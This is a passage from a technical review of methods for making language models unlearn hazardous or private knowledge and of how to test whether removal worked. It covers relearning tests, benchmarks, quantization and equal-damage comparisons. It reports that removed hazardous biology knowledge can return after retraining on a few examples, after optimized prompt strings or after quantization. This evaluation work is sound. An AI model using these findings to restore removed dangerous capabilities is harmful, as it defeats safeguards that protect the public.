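The results on a real model were weaker. The researchers removed hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 2B by shrinking all its weights by a quarter and then distilling. This slowed relearning, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The distillation used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining, which the researchers suspect was too little.

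### How the model learned the facts

Even without special modules, how a model learns a fact affects how cleanly a developer can remove it. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught several models the same facts about invented people in different wordings, then applied two unlearning methods to some of those facts. One was gradient ascent. The other trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model.

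Teaching the model each fact to be removed in three paraphrases instead of one made those facts harder to remove without harming the rest. Paraphrasing the facts to be kept made removal easier. Paraphrasing both improved the overall trade-off between removing some facts and keeping the others, so a developer who doesn't yet know what people will ask to have removed could paraphrase everything.

Removal was hardest when a paragraph mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, such as a person's birth date and career in a biography. It was easier when the request covered whole paragraphs, or when each fact in a mixed paragraph had its own sentence. This fits the account of shared directions, since facts learned in the same sentence share much of their context.

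It also suggests a limit on labelling whole documents. Labelling a biography as a whole can't make the model store the birth date in one place and the career in another, though Cloud and colleagues showed that routing can work on single tokens. Wu and colleagues taught all their facts by fine-tuning, and it is still unknown whether the same holds for facts learned in pretraining.

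## Testing whether the removal worked

The same tests apply whether a developer edits a finished model or deletes a module built to be removable. The table starts with the tests that take the least effort to run, since a model that fails early doesn't need the rest.

| Test | What failure usually means |
|---|---|
| Questions about the target, in multiple-choice form and in free text | The capability is still there, or the edit changed only one form of answer |
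| Subjects close to the target | The edit changed components that the target shares with its neighbours |
| Unrelated subjects and ordinary text | The edit was far too large, or it disturbed units that every task needs |
| Brief retraining on related data, then the target questions again | The edit suppressed the knowledge without removing it |
| Comparison with a model that never saw the target data | The edit removed too little, or more than the goal required |

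The developer should repeat the tests on quantized versions, because rounding can bring removed knowledge back.

### Asking about the target

Evaluators can score a multiple-choice question by taking the letter, A to D, or the full answer text to which the model assigns the highest probability. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that this choice can reverse the conclusion about whether unlearning worked. After brief retraining, unlearned models returned to about their original accuracy on hazardous biology when scored by letter, but not when scored by text, especially if the unlearning method was NPO. In another test, which put a specially optimized string in front of each question, accuracy was 53.9% by letter but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer itself.

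The capability should be absent from both free-text and multiple-choice answers. Free text matters more for most uses, and a model can keep its multiple-choice scores even when it can no longer write.

Automatic scores for free text can mislead too. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives the example of a question about which language an author writes in. After unlearning, the probability of the reference answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06 and the word overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, but the response still contained the key word, "English". With gradient ascent, the model repeated words such as "always", which also gets a low overlap score. A person or another model has to judge a sample of the answers to tell these cases apart.

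### Neighbouring and unrelated abilities

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested 12 unlearning methods at three distances from the target. The table shows three of these methods, applied to hazardous biology and cybersecurity in Llama 3.1 8B. The neighbouring subjects are virology, college biology and computer security from MMLU. Accuracy losses are shares of the original accuracy.

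| Method | Accuracy lost, hazardous questions | Accuracy lost, neighbouring subjects | Perplexity on neighbouring text, after ÷ before | Perplexity on Wikipedia, after ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | about 10² | 1.0 |
| NPO | 29.4% | 16.4% | about 10³⁰ | 1.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | about 10⁷⁰ | about 10³ |

A developer who checked only perplexity on Wikipedia would have passed both RMU and NPO, because their damage was confined to the subject. That pattern fits broad sharing much better than broken high-magnitude units, since the model needs those units for Wikipedia text too. Gradient ascent damaged everything, so either explanation could apply to it. Some of the loss on MMLU's virology questions may also be intended, because there is no sharp line between hazardous and ordinary virology.

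Image classifiers show the same pattern. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), several methods that made a classifier forget the class "aquarium fish" noticeably lowered its accuracy on related classes.

### Benchmarks with overlapping data

Most benchmarks keep the forget and retain questions far apart, which makes unlearning look easier than it is. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) puts one question of each kind in the same prompt, such as a question about Harry Potter followed by one about another fantasy series. It then measures how much of the original model's answer to the retain question survives. After negative preference optimization (NPO), this score was 0.30 for the retain question alone and 0.15 for the combined prompt. When the target was hazardous science, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.06.

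These drops probably overstate the harm. The original model would presumably also word its answer differently when given two questions, but Hu and colleagues give no score for it on combined prompts.

Another of their tests avoids this problem by replacing one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with a term from the forget data, leaving the right answer unchanged. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7% after RMU, but hardly changed after gradient ascent or NPO. RMU had apparently made the model fail when certain words appeared, whatever the question.

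Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DUSK*, built the overlap into the training data. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also covers 12 who appear in no other. After a request to remove one document, the model should lose that document's wording and its 12 unique professors, but keep the 60 shared ones. Most of the nine methods they tested could remove the wording, but often couldn't erase the unique facts without damaging the shared ones. This demonstrates the problem clearly because the experimenters know exactly which facts also appear in other documents.

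### Brief retraining

Relearning tests differ mainly in the data they use, which determines what recovery means. Retraining on the forget set is the weakest test, since any model would learn something from it. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on one TOFU task, with a language model as the judge. One pass of retraining on the forget set weakened the unlearning from both this method and a rival, but without a control it is unclear how much of the change was recovery and how much was new learning.

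Xiao and colleagues describe a better design, which Deeb and Roger used in 2024. The developer makes the model unlearn the whole forget set, retrains it on one part and tests it on the other. If the two parts contain independent facts, the retraining data doesn't include the test answers. In such tests, retraining recovered more than 88% of the knowledge that leading unlearning methods had removed.

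Retraining on very little data can restore a capability that unlearning appeared to remove. Feng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Łucki and colleagues in which a model answered 64.4% of hazardous biology questions correctly before unlearning with RMU and 29.9% afterward. Retraining on five examples from the retain set raised its score to 62.4%. Five harmless examples can't teach the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

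Hu and colleagues varied how closely the retraining text related to the target, but none of it contained the answers to the test questions. The scores measure how much of the original model's answers came back after NPO.

| Retraining text | Hazardous science | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Loosely related to the target | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Same general field | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Meaningless placeholder text | 0.15 | 0.29 |

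The gain from placeholder text on hazardous science is suspicious because the unlearned model's answers had become close to gibberish, so retraining on almost anything could have made them more readable and increased their overlap with the originals. On a third dataset, about famous people, placeholder text lowered the score for all three methods tested, although the paper's summary reports an improvement everywhere.

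Retraining can also teach the model how to pass the test. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model that predates TOFU, on some multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on other questions from the set rose significantly, although it had no earlier knowledge of those authors to recover. Feng and colleagues attribute this to accidental patterns in the questions.

They suspect that optimized prompts can also contain answers. A string of 100 tokens holds at most about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers to 55% of the 1,300 biology questions. But the attack they criticize optimized the string on fewer than ten questions, so there was little opportunity to encode answers to the rest.

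To separate new learning from knowledge that was never removed, a retraining test can give the same retraining to a control model that never saw the target data. Suppose the unlearned model rises from 27% to 60% and the control rises from 26% to 43%. New learning then explains about 17 points of the recovery, and the other 16 or so probably come from knowledge still in the unlearned model. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), a model unlearned with a new method regained the forgotten answers more slowly than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but it still fell short of a model retrained without the target data.

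### When a broken model looks secure

A model may fail to relearn a removed capability because it has lost the ability to learn. Ataee and Triantafillou retrained each of their unlearned models with the same budget. The model unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points on the hazardous questions, while those unlearned with gradient ascent and two other methods, all of which ruined the model, regained at most 1.2. Those three methods would rank best if relearning were the only measure.

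Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, draw a distinction that helps here. Forgetting is reversible if brief retraining restores the original performance, and irreversible if it doesn't. For irreversible forgetting to count as a success, the lasting loss must also be confined to the forget set. They sent Yi-6B up to 100 removal requests in a row and then retrained it. These are the accuracies for gradient ascent after 100 requests:

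| Learning rate | Data | Original | Unlearned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | Forget set | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| 0.000005 | Retain set | 65.5% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | Forget set | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| 0.00003 | Retain set | 65.5% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

An unlearned model can look ruined even when the damage is reversible. To distinguish reversible from irreversible damage before retraining, Xu and colleagues compared the models' internal activations before and after unlearning. For each layer, they measured how closely the main directions of variation aligned. They also used centered kernel alignment, which is near 1 if two models arrange the same inputs in the same way and near 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common. Both measures stayed high in the reversible cases and fell sharply, without recovering, in the irreversible ones. Retraining on unrelated text restored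 the activations about as well as retraining on the forget set did.

In these runs with Yi-6B, none of the six methods caused a lasting drop in accuracy on the forget set alone. Wherever forget accuracy stayed low, retain accuracy did too. The retraining itself may also have caused some of the failures to recover. In one setting, a gentler version of gradient ascent left the two accuracies at 77.0% and 64.0%, and retraining then lowered them to 61.6% and 54.4%.

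In a model with massive activations, a sharp change in a layer's main direction could also mean that unlearning had destroyed one of those activations. Recording them in the same runs would show whether irreversible collapse begins with their destruction.

### Comparing methods at equal damage

Almost any unlearning method can remove more of a capability if the developer accepts more damage to the rest of the model. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) notes that raising the learning rate or the weight on the forget loss lowers accuracy on the forget set but often breaks the model. A ranking of methods at their usual settings may therefore mostly reflect how aggressive those settings are.

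The numbers in this example are invented:

| Method and setting | Hazardous questions correct | Points lost on neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64% | 0 |
| Method A, usual setting | 30% | 12 |
| Method A, gentler setting | 52% | 3 |
| Method B, usual setting | 40% | 3 |
| Method B, stronger setting | 30% | 7 |

When A and B each lose 3 points on neighbouring subjects, B has removed 24 points of hazardous knowledge and A has removed 12. When each is run until the hazardous-knowledge score falls to 30%, B loses 7 points on neighbouring subjects and A loses 12. A seems better at removal only at the usual settings, where it brings the score down to 30% and B brings it down to 40%.

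The two kinds of matching can rank the methods differently if one method is better for small removals and the other for large ones. The developer should then compare the methods at the largest loss that would be acceptable in the released model. The comparison also depends on how damage is measured, since methods that look equally harmful by one measure can differ widely by another, as they did in the RepSelect experiments.

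Wybitul and colleagues made their comparisons by running every method at four to six settings and drawing a curve of damage against forgetting. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, propose a cheaper way, which mixes the weights from before and after unlearning:

mixed weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

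They choose the largest α that keeps performance on retained data close to the original, then compare how much the mixed models have forgotten. They measure this with extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the tester has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If the model needs three tokens out of ten, the score is about 0.7.

Before mixing, gradient ascent removed more than NPO but also ruined the retained answers. After mixing, with 5% of TOFU's data as the target in Llama 2 7B, extraction strength on the forget set was 0.70 for gradient ascent and 0.11 for NPO, so NPO removed more. With 1% as the target, gradient ascent removed more, scoring 0.13 against NPO's 0.25. The retained scores were only approximately matched, at 0.78 and 0.72 in the 5% comparison.

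Mixing shrinks every weight change by the factor α, so quantization is probably more likely to restore the removed knowledge in a mixed model. A developer who plans to release one should repeat the quantization test on it.

### How much loss is correct

A model retrained without the target data shows how much forgetting to aim for. Wybitul and colleagues stopped unlearning soon after the model's loss on biology text exceeded the loss of a model trained without biology. They regard any further increase in loss as damage to the model, not removal of knowledge.

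Comparison with a model retrained without the forget data also helps to judge collateral damage. By the strict definition of unlearning that Yoon and colleagues favour, a method must also remove any useful ability that the model learned only from the forget data, because a retrained model would lack it. Suppose the original model scores 70% on immunology, the retrained model 66%, and the unlearned model 58%. Of the 12 points lost, the definition requires the loss of 4, and only the other 8 are collateral damage. Without the retrained model, a developer would count all 12 as collateral damage, and might reject a method that had done exactly what the definition required.

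Retraining a large model is usually too expensive. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a smaller retrained model or the last version saved before the target data entered training, provided that the developer explains what the substitute can't show.

A developer may reply that it never aimed to match a retrained model. A company that wants to block help with pathogens has no reason to give up the immunology its model learned from virology papers. Yoon and colleagues accept this goal as legitimate but would call it suppression. Under that goal, the model's immunology score should be compared with the original model's, so all 12 points count as damage.

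This goal requires the developer to decide what to block, which can't be determined from a reference model. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Botox, a medicine made from botulinum toxin, is a suitable treatment for migraines. The toxin is also a potential weapon.

Suppression may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, where users can't change the weights, but it is a poor safeguard for published weights if five harmless examples can undo it.

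### Right answers from the wrong features

An unlearned model can match a retrained one on every test question and still work differently inside. In *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove that if two such models rely on different features, a single training step on their final layers can make their outputs diverge.

They also show that removing data can require a model to learn something new. In their mathematical example, every input contains an easy shortcut that always gives the right label and a harder pattern that gives the right label for the retained examples but the wrong one for the forgotten examples. The pattern is stronger in the forgotten examples, by just enough that the two groups cancel out. If 10% of the data is in the forget set, the pattern has a strength of 0.1 in the retained examples and 0.9 in the forgotten ones,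 so the retained examples contribute 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in favour of the pattern and the forgotten ones contribute 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 against it.

A model trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. Removing the forgotten examples makes the pattern useful, and a model retrained without them relies on the pattern almost entirely. After unlearning with random labels, the model still relies mostly on the shortcut when the forget set is small, even with further training on the retained data. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance but can take nearly as long as retraining.

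Dolgova and colleagues then tested eight unlearning methods on a small image classifier, removing 20 of its 100 classes. They froze each model's features and trained a new final layer to recognize flowers. The retrained model reached 90.3% accuracy and the original 89.7%, while the unlearned models ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%. The features of the highest-scoring unlearned model had barely changed, so good transfer doesn't show that a removal worked. For one of the weaker methods, most of the lost accuracy returned when they added back the features that the retrained model had and the unlearned one lacked, but not when they added random features.

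If language models behave in the same way, some collateral damage will appear only when someone adapts the model to a new task. A developer could look for it by fine-tuning the original and unlearned models on the same harmless task and comparing the results. Measuring the features directly would be much harder. Dolgova and colleagues used 20 training runs for each set of models, which would be too expensive for a large language model.
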